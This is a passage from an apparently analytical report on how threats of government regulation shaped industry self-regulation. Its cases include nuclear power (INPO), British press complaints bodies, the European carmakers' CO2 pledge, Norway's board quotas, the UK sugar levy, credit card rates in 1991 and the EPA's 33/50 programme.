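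The grades also affected insurance costs. Utilities insured their plants against damage and lost power through a mutual company they owned, which could see the grades and charged the best plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none ever tried.

Like auditors under peer review, utilities inspected their competitors in private. But INPO chose the inspectors, kept the inspected utility's own staff off the team, and regularly gave poor grades in front of every other chief executive.

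INPO's authority grew after a confrontation with Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees had been sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but was not satisfied with the company's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but it had not been enough to resolve the problems before the NRC shut the plant down.

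### Why the nuclear operators kept improving

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the nuclear power industry after Three Mile Island, Rees attributed the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to the utilities' dependence on one another and the presence of a government regulator. Officials he quoted said the utilities had behaved like separate islands before the 1979 accident. Afterwards, each had reason to worry about the worst operator in the industry, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them.

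This partly solves the problem of free-riding. Although a single nuclear operator could do little to guarantee the industry's future, it could destroy it, so the other operators had good reason to find the weakest plant and lend it staff.

The nuclear industry still needed a way to deal with a company that would not listen. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC could close a plant, and Philadelphia Electric's managers had to obey a shutdown order even if they ignored a disapproving letter from their peers.

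Plants did become safer and more reliable. The Oil Spill Commission reported fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. INPO wrote in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that, at the end of 2024, the median plant could supply more than 93 per cent of its maximum output. It also acknowledged that emergency shutdowns had increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and that the industry was struggling to halve the number of significant events from the 2021 level.

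It is harder to show that INPO caused the improvement. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO and answers to the NRC, so there is no comparison group. Owners also have a commercial reason to avoid breakdowns, because an idle reactor is expensive.

INPO's secrecy makes its contribution even harder to judge. Its officials told GAO that publishing evaluations would make utilities defensive and their staff less candid. That is plausible, but the public loses information. Over two years, NRC staff decided about 12 times not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in a confidential report. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes said that INPO's inspections are not rigorous enough and questioned whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial.

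### British newspapers and the last chance

British newspapers faced a more explicit threat in the late 1980s, when anger at tabloid intrusions into private lives led members of Parliament to support bills on privacy and a right of reply. The government appointed a committee under David Calcutt, a senior lawyer, and in December 1989 the minister David Mellor warned that the press was "drinking in the last chance saloon".

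Calcutt's report of June 1990 recommended giving newspapers 18 months to prove that a new Press Complaints Commission could work, and having Parliament create a statutory tribunal if they failed. The industry replaced its old Press Council with the commission by January 1991 and adopted a code of practice. When Calcutt reviewed the commission two years later, he concluded that it was not an effective regulator and recommended the tribunal, but the government rejected his advice.

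Newspapers thus learned that they could fail an official test without losing self-regulation. They did tighten their code after Princess Diana's death in 1997, amid intense public anger at photographers. But the Press Complaints Commission depended on publishers for funding and could not fine them or compel evidence. In 2009 it reported no new evidence that phone hacking at the *News of the World* had gone beyond the two men already convicted. News emerged in July 2011 that the paper had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl, Milly Dowler. The paper closed within days, and the prime minister announced an inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson.

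Leveson's report of November 2012 still left regulation to the press, but proposed that an outside body check whether the industry's regulator was independent and effective. Parliament added a financial incentive to join a recognised regulator in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. A publisher that didn't join one would normally have to pay the legal costs of anyone who sued it over a story, even if the publisher won. The section needed a minister's order to take effect, and no minister made one.

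The press industry launched the Independent Press Standards Organisation in September 2014. Most national newspapers joined it, and it refused to seek recognition. It could fine a publisher up to £1 million but imposed no fines in its first ten years. Another regulator, Impress, won recognition in 2016 but attracted mainly small publishers. The government announced in 2018 that it would repeal section 40, and Parliament did so in the Media Act 2024.

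Publishers had a serious objection to section 40, because it could have punished a newspaper for printing a true story. Many politicians agreed, and others feared hostile coverage. This made section 40 a less credible threat than the reserve power over solicitors' complaints, even though both needed only a minister's decision. Using section 40 would have set the government against most of the national press and exposed it to accusations of threatening free speech, while using the power over solicitors risked a quarrel with the Law Society.

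Threats of state regulation changed how the British press regulated itself, and each new regulator had stronger formal powers than the one before it. The evidence that the threats changed reporters' conduct is weaker. Criminal trials and civil claims probably did more to end phone hacking, because they sent journalists to prison and cost publishers hundreds of millions of pounds.

### American online privacy programmes

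In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, told Congress that only 14 per cent of the commercial websites in its sample gave visitors any notice of how they handled personal information. The next month its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, said new legislation would be appropriate unless the industry had effective programmes by the end of the year.

Companies quickly formed alliances, published principles and paid for seals that certified their privacy policies. By early 2000, 88 per cent of sampled websites posted at least one statement about privacy. However, only 20 per cent even partly followed all four of the FTC's principles, which were to tell visitors what data a site collected, give them a choice about how it was used, let them see their own data and keep it secure. In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a law.

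The FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped that request in October 2001, and several of the programmes disappeared at about the same time. The Individual Reference Services Group, formed in 1997 by companies that sold personal records, closed in 2001. The Privacy Leadership Initiative, which large companies had founded in 2000, was gone by 2002. The Network Advertising Initiative, whose principles the FTC had endorsed in 2000, shrank to a handful of members. It grew again later in the decade, when the FTC returned to online advertising.

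Participation in the internet advertisers' programme seems to have risen and fallen with the chance of regulation. When the threat changed in 2001, many internet advertising companies were also failing as technology shares crashed, and a 1999 financial privacy law had already made some of the voluntary rules less relevant. But neither explains why the programme recovered when the FTC became interested again.

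### Whether pledges reduce support for a law

Privacy statements spread much faster than good privacy practices. Survey experiments suggest that an industry may be able to avoid regulation this way, because the public pays more attention to how many companies take part than to what they promise.

In research with Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, Malhotra (2019) asked environmental activists, political officials and ordinary citizens whether they supported strict laws, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described voluntary pledges and asked again. The pledges varied in whether companies promised containers with 70 or 30 per cent recycled content, and in whether all companies or only half took part.

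Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of the researchers' simulations without a pledge, but in only 4 per cent when the whole industry made the demanding pledge. A weak pledge by every company was almost as effective, at 16 per cent, but a demanding pledge by half the industry made little difference. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide "greenwashing", or making a show of environmental concern, may work, and that outside bodies may therefore need to audit companies and publicise what they find.

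*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports the opposite effect. In two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free egg production, company announcements could increase public support for legislation, but the effect depended on people's political views. One explanation is that people see a company's decision to change as a sign that there is a problem worth regulating.

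The two results may be compatible because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and his colleagues tested support for laws much stricter than the pledges, so respondents could see a pledge as a reasonable substitute. The laws in the other studies would have required the same practices that companies had already adopted. Such a law may seem more practical once some companies comply, and those companies may want it because it would impose the same costs on their competitors. A pledge may therefore help an industry avoid a strict law while making a modest one more likely.

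Both sets of experiments measured opinions, which a legislature may ignore. The experiments also cannot show how long the effect lasts. Newspapers calmed their critics in 1991 by creating a new complaints body, but that did not protect the papers when the public learned about phone hacking twenty years later.

### Once the threat has passed

Héritier and Eckert studied how the threat of legislation affected self-regulation in the plastics and paper industries, which had both made voluntary environmental agreements at the European level. They found that the threat made both industries willing to regulate themselves. Once the industries had averted legislation, however, they carried out their promises under only weak government control. The two industries performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attributed to differences in market incentives.

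An industry needs continued pressure to keep a promise unless keeping it saves money. In recycling, for example, paper mills use waste paper as a raw material, so collecting more of it can pay for itself. Plastic is harder to sort, and recycled plastic often costs more than new material.

The same reasoning helps explain the American cases. A nuclear operator that avoided breakdowns sold more electricity and paid less for insurance. An advertising company that collected less personal data gave up something it could sell, so it had little commercial reason to keep limiting collection once the FTC lost interest.

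This also makes it hard to credit threats with success. If self-regulation lasts mainly where it is profitable, some of the companies might have improved without a threat. But a threat can help by forcing competitors to organise something that would benefit them all. For example, nuclear operators could have inspected one another before 1979 but didn't.

### When a threat broke up an agreement

The European container standard mentioned earlier shows that a threat can also divide companies. A committee dominated by companies that moved freight between road and rail proposed a container that would have held up to 33 of the pallets commonly used in Europe, compared with 25 in a similar international container. The European Commission refused to say how it might make the standard compulsory, and rumours spread that companies would have to phase out their other containers.

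Operators who had ignored the committee now had a reason to join it. Barge owners objected that their vessels could fit only three of the new containers side by side instead of four. Deep-sea shipping companies persuaded the European Parliament to narrow the design to fit their ships, although it would then no longer have held pallets efficiently, which was its main purpose. Road hauliers and shipping companies also won over the member states' governments. The Commission lost interest in the policy behind the standard and withdrew the proposal in March 2008.

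Meyer concluded that a threat of state regulation raises the stakes and so draws in companies with different interests that would otherwise have stayed out. Once the dispute is political, opponents can also block a proposal without paying for the technical work. The strong government control that makes a threat credible can therefore give opponents more opportunities to block a proposal.

Meyer may have overestimated how well the process was working before the threat. When the Commission stepped in, six years after the preliminary agreement, the industry as a whole had still not adopted the design. The committee may have reached agreement only because everyone else could ignore the result. In that case, the threat revealed a conflict that would have emerged anyway when the committee tried to get other operators to use its containers.

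The case also differs from the others because some of the companies threatened with legislation wanted it. Those that had designed the container would have gained if the Commission had forced it on their competitors. Nuclear operators all lost from an accident, whoever caused it, but a container design that suited one group imposed costs on another, and a threat could not remove that conflict.

### What made improvement last

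In the nuclear industry, every company had to take part, and experts regularly examined its work. Poor performance cost a company money and embarrassed its chief executive, and the state regulator stayed in place after the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was created. By contrast, newspapers could reject a recognised regulator without financial penalty while section 40 was unused, and internet companies could abandon a privacy programme and lose little more than a seal on their websites.

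The utilities' record with coal ash suggests that nuclear executives were not simply more responsible people. According to the Oil Spill Commission, political opposition blocked federal and state regulation of this toxic waste from coal-fired power stations. Utilities promised to manage it under a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency let them. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash collapsed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. It belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants and was a member of INPO. Its nuclear plants were thus subject to intensive peer inspection, while its coal ash came under a loose voluntary plan. Some difference in care is reasonable because coal ash is less dangerous than a reactor, but a spill at one site also posed little threat to other utilities' power stations.

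Offshore oil drilling shows that it matters who runs self-regulation. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the industry's safety standards, many of which the government adopted as regulations, while also lobbying against stricter rules. An industry representative told the Oil Spill Commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". After a North Sea disaster in 1988, regulators in other countries required every company to have a complete safety management system. The institute opposed such a requirement in the United States for years. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both.

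After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the presidential commission that investigated the disaster recommended a safety institute modelled partly on the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It warned that copying INPO would be difficult because oil companies were more varied, moved their rigs and did not want competitors to see their technology. But it insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute. The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but placed it within the American Petroleum Institute.

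The NRC is now reducing its inspections, which will test how much INPO depends on it. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the commissioners voted on 25 March 2026 for a leaner oversight system. Together with other changes, some of them still proposals, it will cut baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC cited the industry's improved performance over 25 years as justification. It has also instructed its staff to assess the combined effect of its regulatory changes by December 2028 and then review its agreement with INPO. If Rees was right about the regulator's importance, INPO will find it harder to discipline a stubborn utility as the NRC reduces its oversight. INPO's grades remain secret, so outsiders will have to look for signs of this in emergency shutdowns and other reported events.

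## Ultimatums with a target and a deadline

Ministers who warn an industry rarely say how much improvement would satisfy them, so both sides can argue afterwards about whether the warning worked. The complaint targets for solicitors were numerical, but the Law Society faced no automatic consequence when it missed one. In a few other cases, the government or the industry set a numerical target and a deadline, and officials said they would legislate if the industry fell short. The table compares conduct under the threat with conduct once the law applied. It includes the British soft drinks levy, a scheduled tax, for contrast.

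| | Starting point | Target | Before the law applied | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women on the boards of Norwegian public limited companies | 9% (January 2004) | 40% by July 2005 | 15.5% (July 2005) | 36% (January 2008) |
| Average CO2 emissions of new cars in the EU | 186 g/km (1995) | 140 g/km by 2008 | 163 g/km (2004), about 154 (2008) | About 120 g/km (2015) |
| Illegal posts deleted after ordinary users' reports in Germany | Facebook 46%, YouTube 10%, Twitter 1% (summer 2016) | Most within 24 hours, final check by March 2017 | Facebook 39%, YouTube 90%, Twitter 1% (early 2017) | No comparable test |
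| British soft drinks with enough sugar to be taxed | 51.7% (before March 2016) | Tax from April 2018 | 19.5 points below trend (February 2018) | 33.8 points below trend (February 2019) |
| Sugar in other British foods | 2015 level | 20% lower by 2020 | 3.5% lower (2020) | No equivalent tax |
| Added sugar in British milk-based drinks | 2017 level | 20% lower by 2021 | 29.7% lower (2020) | Levy due in 2028 |

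### Norwegian company boards

In June 2003 Norway's government put forward a bill to reserve about 40 per cent of company board seats for each sex. The minister responsible, Laila Dåvøy, said that women held only 7 per cent of the seats in private companies and that their number had hardly risen in the year since the government first presented the idea (*Nordic women get a shot at boardroom equality*, Mail & Guardian, 2003).

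State-owned companies had to comply from January 2004. Under the bill, the rules would take effect for privately owned public limited companies, which can sell shares to the public, only if they had not reached the goal voluntarily by 1 July 2005, according to a committee report from Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament. The parties broadly agreed on the law but not on when it should start. The record of Stortinget's debate that November shows that Labour and the Socialist Left wanted it in force within weeks, with a two-year transition, while the Conservatives, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party preferred that companies reach the goal voluntarily.

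Companies responded only modestly. Statistics Norway's *Board of directors in public limited companies, by actors and gender* (2005) reports that women held 9.0 per cent of board seats in January 2004 and 11.8 per cent a year later. On the day of the deadline they held 418 of 2,689 seats, or 15.5 per cent, according to Statistics Norway's count, which excludes deputies. Only 17 per cent of companies met the rule for shareholder-elected directors, according to Statistics Norway's *Long way to go before 40 per cent target is reached* (2005). The employers' confederation had meanwhile started Female Future, a training and networking programme that Eurofound, an EU research agency, described as a response to the new rules.

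The law took effect in January 2006 and gave companies two years to comply. A new centre-left government threatened to dissolve any company that refused (DW, *New Law in Norway Gives Businesswomen a Boost*, 2006). The share of companies that met all the rules rose from 17.5 to 38 per cent in the first year (Statistics Norway, *Twice as many PLC fulfil the gender demands*, 2007). It was 78 per cent at the final deadline in January 2008 and 95 per cent that July (Statistics Norway, *95 per cent fulfil gender requirements*, 2008).

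Some of the delay was unavoidable, because companies normally elect directors once a year, at shareholders' meetings. But the transition period gave them only two such meetings, as Nordic Labour Journal's *Norway pushes ahead with boardroom equality* pointed out, the same number they had between the vote in Parliament and the voluntary deadline. Women's share of seats rose by about 6 percentage points over the first two rounds of meetings and by about 18 over the next two. Some companies may have used the earlier period to look for candidates, in which case the threat had more effect than the 2005 figures suggest.

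A general change in attitudes does not explain the later rise either. Statistics Norway's *Limited companies are run by men* (2008) reports that during 2007 women's share of board seats rose from 25 to 36 per cent in public limited companies but stayed at 17 per cent in private limited companies, which the quota did not cover.

IceNews reported that some companies escaped the quota by changing their legal form, which could have made compliance look better than it was. In July 2007, 57 per cent of 517 public limited companies complied, according to Statistics Norway's *Six out of ten fulfil the gender demands* (2007). By the following February, only 459 such companies remained. Even if all 58 missing companies had been breaking the rule, their departure would have raised compliance only to 64 per cent, so most of the rise came from companies that changed their boards.

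Free-riding is the most likely explanation for the weak response before 2005. The government was going to judge companies as a group, so a company that appointed three women in 2004 could not stop the law if the others did nothing. From 2006 each company was responsible for its own board. Some companies may also have expected an extension because the governing parties preferred a voluntary result.

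### The European carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that new cars sold by its members in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than the 1995 average of 186 grams. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009. The promises were meant to avoid EU legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005).

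The promise seemed to be working for several years, but its early obligations were easy. ACEA's interim target for 2003 was 165 to 170 grams, while a straight line from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have required about 158. The average fell to 163 grams in 2004, about 9 grams above that line, and the European Commission still found that all three associations had met every obligation up to then.

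Progress had also slowed. Just Auto's *Belgium* reported that emissions fell steeply in the late 1990s but barely changed after 2001. An anonymous EU official told the same outlet that people in the Commission generally knew carmakers would miss the target, but that it was "politically incorrect to say it". Transport & Environment's *New figures show car manufacturers failing on CO2* reported a cut of only 1.8 per cent in one year, when European manufacturers needed 3.3 per cent. ACEA's secretary general still saw "absolutely no reason" to conclude that carmakers would fail.

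According to WordDisk's online encyclopedia entry *ACEA agreement*, the Commission began to prepare binding limits in late 2006, acknowledged in February 2007 that the agreement had failed, and proposed a regulation that December. The average new car emitted about 154 grams in 2008 and about 120 in 2015, when the new limit of 130 grams applied in full. The real improvement was smaller, because laboratory tests increasingly understated emissions on the road.

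Free-riding is a better explanation than the years carmakers need to develop a new model, because a decade was long enough to replace most of the cars they sold. Each association had to meet its target collectively, as DieselNet's *EU* explains, so no manufacturer had its own limit. A maker of heavy cars could hope that makers of small ones would bring the average down. World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* adds that the costs were likely to fall unevenly on ACEA's members and that the public could not see how they were shared.

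Dawson and Segerson's model suggests that a collective target can still work if missing it is certain to bring a sanction. Here the sanction was uncertain and slow. Just Auto reported that the Commission had threatened legislation for months before the environment commissioner proposed it, and the resulting limit did not fully apply until seven years after the original deadline. That delay made the punishment mild for any company that gives little weight to distant costs.

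### Deleting illegal posts in Germany

In 2015 Facebook, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube, promised a task force set up by Germany's justice ministry that they would delete most illegal hate posts within 24 hours of a report. Two ministries then paid jugendschutz.net, a youth protection organisation, to check whether they did.

In July and August 2016, testers from jugendschutz.net found 622 posts that broke German criminal law, for example by denying the Holocaust or displaying banned symbols. They first reported the posts from ordinary user accounts. If a post was still online a week later, they reported it again through a privileged account where the platform offered one, and finally by email to the company's support staff. The ordinary reports led Facebook to remove 46 per cent of the posts, YouTube 10 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent, according to jugendschutz.net's *Löschung rechtswidriger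 Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2016).

According to the news report *Germany* (2016), the justice minister, Heiko Maas, said on 1 November 2016 that the checks would continue until March and threatened legal measures if the removal rates stayed so low. The testers repeated the checks in January and February 2017 with 540 posts. In jugendschutz.net's second report of the same title (2017), YouTube's rate had risen to 90 per cent, Facebook's had fallen to 39 per cent and Twitter's was still 1 per cent. Each platform accounted for only 180 of the posts, so chance could explain Facebook's decline but not YouTube's improvement.

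Twitter's response was largely symbolic. It had added new ways to report hate speech and widened its rules against it, but in the second test it removed none of the posts within 24 hours of an ordinary user's report.

Technical difficulty cannot fully explain these results. When the testers emailed the companies directly in 2017, YouTube and Twitter removed every remaining post and Facebook removed 88 per cent. The companies could therefore recognise and delete illegal posts. Ordinary reports are harder to handle because there are far more of them and many are unfounded, but YouTube showed that a large company could do much better within six months. Across all stages, the platforms removed between 93 and 100 per cent of the posts in 2017. A minister looking only at those totals would have concluded that the ultimatum had worked.

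It is also unclear how much the threat contributed to YouTube's improvement. After the first test, jugendschutz.net gave the companies its results and suggested changes, so YouTube may have corrected a fault that its managers had not known about.

The bill before the Bundestag, the German parliament, cited the rates of 90, 39 and 1 per cent as evidence that voluntary commitments were not enough. The law covered YouTube even though it had kept the promise. From January 2018, social networks had to give users a way to complain about illegal content, according to *Ein halbes Jahr NetzDG* (2018), a critique of the law's first six months by Bitkom, the digital industry's association.

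Later tests do not show clearly what the law changed, because they covered different content or used different kinds of reports. For instance, the German reporting office REspect! (2026) found that about half of the posts it had reported in 2025 under one criminal provision stayed online. The rates varied widely between offences. Platforms must also prioritise the office's notices, so ordinary users' reports may have different results.

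### Sugar in British drinks and other foods

In the summer of 2016, a few months after announcing the soft drinks levy, a scheduled tax on sugary drinks, the British government set the rest of the food industry a voluntary target of cutting sugar by 20 per cent by 2020, including 5 per cent in the first year. *Childhood obesity*, the plan that set this target, warned that ministers would use "other levers" if progress was insufficient.

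The drinks makers cut sugar much further, and they made roughly half of the change before the tax began. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* found that the share of eligible drinks below the sugar threshold jumped by a further 8 percentage points when the levy took effect. Producers cut sugar so widely that the levy raised £240 million in its first year instead of the forecast £520 million, according to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025).

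Progress on other foods was slight. Retailers and manufacturers cut sugar content by 2 per cent in the first year (Public Health England, 2018). The final assessment, the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022), reports that the sales-weighted average sugar content of these foods fell by 3.5 per cent in the five years to 2020, compared with 46 per cent for drinks covered by the levy. The sugar content of food from cafés and restaurants hardly changed.

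Some of this difference is technical. Drinks makers can replace sugar with sweeteners and water, but sugar gives biscuits and chocolate much of their bulk. Chocolate makers cut sugar by only 0.9 per cent. However, cereal makers cut it by 14.9 per cent and yogurt makers by 13.5 per cent, so at least some companies could have done more than the average suggests.

Drinks companies had also begun to cut sugar before the levy. In FoodIngredientsFirst's *UK soft drinks industry braces itself for sugar tax*, an industry representative put the reduction at 16 per cent between 2012 and 2016. At that pace, companies would have cut sugar by about 20 per cent in five years, less than half of what they achieved after 2015. According to *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages*, only Tesco and Asda had publicly announced plans to reformulate their drinks before the government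 announced the tax, and many other companies did so afterwards.

The threat to the food industry was also weak. It had a target and a date, but "other levers" could mean almost anything. Nuffield Trust's *Is reducing childhood obesity still a slim prospect* noted that Public Health England, which monitored the programme, had no power to deal with poor performance. In June 2018 the government mentioned possible mandatory and fiscal measures, according to Action on Sugar's *Childhood obesity plan*. The industry missed its target, and in 2025 the government was still relying partly on voluntary action. It cited the practical difficulty of using taxes to change recipes across the industry, though it planned to make large food businesses report how much healthy food they sell.

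The levy did not cover milk-based drinks, such as bottled milkshakes, but in 2018 the government gave their makers a voluntary target of cutting sugar by 20 per cent by 2021 and said it might extend the levy to them. By 2020 they had already cut added sugar by 29.7 per cent. The threat was easy to believe because other drinks companies were already paying the levy. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because sugar in yogurt drinks and plant-based milks fell by only about 7 per cent, although the levy could have been extended to them too.

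### Threatened laws and scheduled laws

The soft drinks levy was coming whatever the industry did. Norwegian companies were in the same position from January 2006, when the quota became law with a final deadline two years away. In both cases much of the change came before any penalty, but companies were preparing for a law rather than trying to prevent one. Norway offers the best comparison between a threatened law and a scheduled one because the target stayed essentially the same, while the consequence of missing it changed from a possible law for all companies to the dissolution of individual ones.

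Even a scheduled law may have little effect at first. A year after Norway's quota took effect, most companies did not comply. British drinks hardly changed in the first weeks after the levy was announced, partly because reformulating a fizzy drink takes at least two years, by manufacturers' own estimate. Scarborough and colleagues noted that manufacturers also had to wait until February 2017 for the government to confirm the tax rates. A government that checks too early may therefore conclude that companies are refusing to change when they are still preparing to do so.

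The pace of change near the deadline is more informative. Drinks makers and Norwegian boards sped up as the penalty approached, while carmakers slowed down for several years in the middle of their agreement. The carmakers may have used up the cheapest improvements, but the slowdown also suggests that few of them feared the consequences of missing the target.

An exact threshold also encourages companies to do just enough to meet it. *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Brogaard and Vyas, 2026) found that drinks with just under 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres rose from 2 per cent of the litres sold before the levy to 10 per cent afterwards. In November 2025 the government decided to lower the threshold to 4.5 grams from January 2028 and extend the levy to milk-based drinks, whose makers had beaten their voluntary target. Soft drinks producers complained that this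 was "moving the goalposts". The government responded by promising no further changes to the levy during the current Parliament.

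## Statistical studies of prices and pollution under threat

An ultimatum covers one industry and one deadline, so the result may depend more on the chemistry of biscuits or the cost of car engines than on the threat. Statistical studies look at many firms under the same threat. A threat of legislation usually reaches a whole industry at once, so researchers can rarely find unthreatened firms to compare. Instead, they compare firms that would lose more from regulation, or have more influence over whether it comes, with firms that have less to lose or less influence. If threats change behaviour, the first group should restrain its prices or pollution more.

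This method misses the threat's effect if every firm holds back equally. It can also show a false effect, because the most exposed firms are often the biggest, and big firms differ from small ones in many other ways.

### Credit card interest in 1991

American banks kept credit card rates high throughout the 1980s. Members of Congress introduced eleven bills to cap them in 1986 and 1987, but all died in committee. On 11 November 1991, President Bush remarked at a dinner that he would "like to see credit card rates down". Within two days the Senate voted 74 to 19 for a cap of 14 per cent, when the largest card companies were charging 19.8 per cent. By 19 November the banks' lobbying and a White House retraction had made the House unlikely to agree. Many members of Congress still wanted to reconsider a cap in 12 or 18 months if rates stayed high. The threat of a cap faded over the winter, and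 by late April 1992 the trade press considered it small.

Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, found that average credit card interest rates fell by about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points more than expected within a year of Bush's remark, and by 2.2 to 2.5 points within four years. In data on nearly 200 card issuers, the 20 largest cut their rates in 1992 by 0.5 to 1.3 points more than the others, depending on how Stango accounted for customers who failed to pay. Politicians had aimed their complaints almost entirely at these large issuers.

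The threat doesn't explain the whole fall. AT&T and other new competitors entered the market at about the same time and competed most directly with the large issuers. Banks were also learning to charge reliable customers less. About three quarters of the four-year fall came after the first year, by which time the threat had gone, so competition is the better explanation for most of it.

Stango therefore examined share prices. In the days after Bush's remark, the large issuers' shares fell 10.6 per cent, while the market fell 3.9 per cent. Stango then examined how shares moved when one of these companies announced a rate cut. A price cut normally hurts competitors, who have to match it or lose customers. Under a threat of legislation, it can help them, because it makes a law less likely and costs them nothing.

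| Whose shares | Rate cuts announced at other times (13) | Rate cuts announced under the threat (3) |
|---|---|---|
| The company that cut its rate | Up less than 1% | Up 12 to 14% |
| Its competitors | Down about 1% | Up 4 to 6% |

*Share price changes in the days around each announcement, after allowing for movements in the market, from Stango.*

The competitors' gains are hard to explain without the threat. Deeper cuts also brought competitors larger gains while the threat lasted and larger losses at other times. But this evidence comes from only three announcements, because Stango had to exclude two more that came too close to Bush's remark. When he extended the threat period by one day to include a bank's cuts, the effect became smaller and less certain.

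The competitors' gains also measure free-riding, but the company that made the cut gained at least twice as much, so it had its own reason to act. Stango could not establish why it gained more. Companies did not race to be first, since after two immediate cuts the other three were spread over several months. One possibility is that a very large issuer could hope to influence Congress by itself, unlike the small firms in the free-riding models.

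### Drug prices and oil prices

Drug companies faced a longer threat when the Clinton administration set out to reform American health care. One proposal would have had Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, pay for prescription drugs and use its size to demand discounts, according to The Incidental Economist's *Even the consideration of drug price controls reduces prices*. In *Gradual Incorporation of Information*, Ellison and Mullin (2001) linked the reform to a 52.3 per cent fall in drug companies' shares relative to the market between January 1992 and October 1993.

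A drug company whose patents have many years left has more to lose from price controls than one whose drugs will soon face cheap copies. In *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, Ellison and Wolfram therefore used remaining patent life to measure how vulnerable companies were. They found that companies with more patent life left slowed their price increases more than their competitors did in 1992 and 1994. So did companies that had recently given more money to politicians through their political action committees.

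In 1993 the companies were hard to tell apart, perhaps because most had pledged to keep price increases below inflation. In a later version of the research, *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, Ellison and Wolfram found that the more vulnerable companies had coordinated on a specific percentage increase for that year. They saw this as an obvious way for the industry to overcome free-riding. A single published figure helps because anyone can see which company has exceeded it.

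This research is limited because neither measure of vulnerability is random. Companies with long patents sell newer drugs, whose prices may change differently even without a threat of regulation. A company that increases its political donations already takes the threat seriously, and it may hold down prices as part of the same plan. Researchers can then use donations to identify which companies responded, but not to estimate how strongly the threat influenced them.

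Erfle and McMillan (1990) studied oil companies during the crisis of 1979, when prices rose sharply and the companies had reason to fear regulation. According to Stango, they found that large domestic companies, which had more influence on the chance of regulation, restrained their prices more than smaller or foreign ones. They also compared two types of oil and found that producers held back more on the one that was more visible to American consumers. Domestic companies may have obtained their crude oil on better terms that year, which could explain the first finding but would not obviously explain the second.

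It is unclear whether restraint outlasted the threat in any of these industries. Credit card rates stayed low, and Stango suggested that the events of 1991 had permanently raised the chance of regulation. When a rumour later spread that President Clinton was reconsidering a cap, shares in three specialist card companies fell by an average of 11 per cent in a day, then recovered once the White House denied it. Investors evidently still thought a cap was possible, but the new competition could have kept rates low without that threat. The findings on drugs and oil concern the years of the threat, so they don't show whether restraint lasted afterwards.

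### Toxic releases and the 33/50 programme

Pollution is harder to change than a price, but American factories have to report it. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began publishing the Toxic Release Inventory, a database of the chemicals that individual plants release. Researchers could then test whether companies with reason to expect a stricter law cut pollution further than the existing law required.

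Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett used data on toxic releases to test their theory that an industry cuts pollution early to discourage a political campaign for regulation. They expected larger cuts where campaigners could organise easily, and they found them in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The main weakness is that they compared totals for whole states, and a state with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors or cleaner industries.

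Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, looked for the same pattern in individual companies. After allowing for other differences, a company's toxic releases were about 0.3 per cent lower when membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, was 1 per cent higher in the states where the company operated. This gives the theory some support, but the result was only of borderline statistical significance.

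Innes and Sam mainly studied the 33/50 programme, which the EPA started in 1991. It asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies that joined faced no penalty for missing the targets. The EPA invited 10,167 companies over the life of the programme, and 1,294 joined. Those that joined included many of the biggest polluters and accounted for 58.8 per cent of the releases in 1990.

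The EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that it would inspect members and non-members in the same way. Innes and Sam suspected that inspectors were easier on members, and that companies joined for this reason. They tested this using data from 1989 to 1995 on 319 manufacturers with 1,257 plants.

| | Companies that joined | Companies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Change in releases before the programme, 1988–90 | −18.5% | −35.5% |
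| Average change in releases, 1991–95 | −50.4% | −33.9% |
| Plants inspected in an average year, 1989–91 | 32.3% | 25.4% |
| Plants inspected in an average year, 1992–95 | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Plants facing enforcement action in an average year, 1989–91 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Plants facing enforcement action in an average year, 1992–95 | 7.5% | 10.6% |

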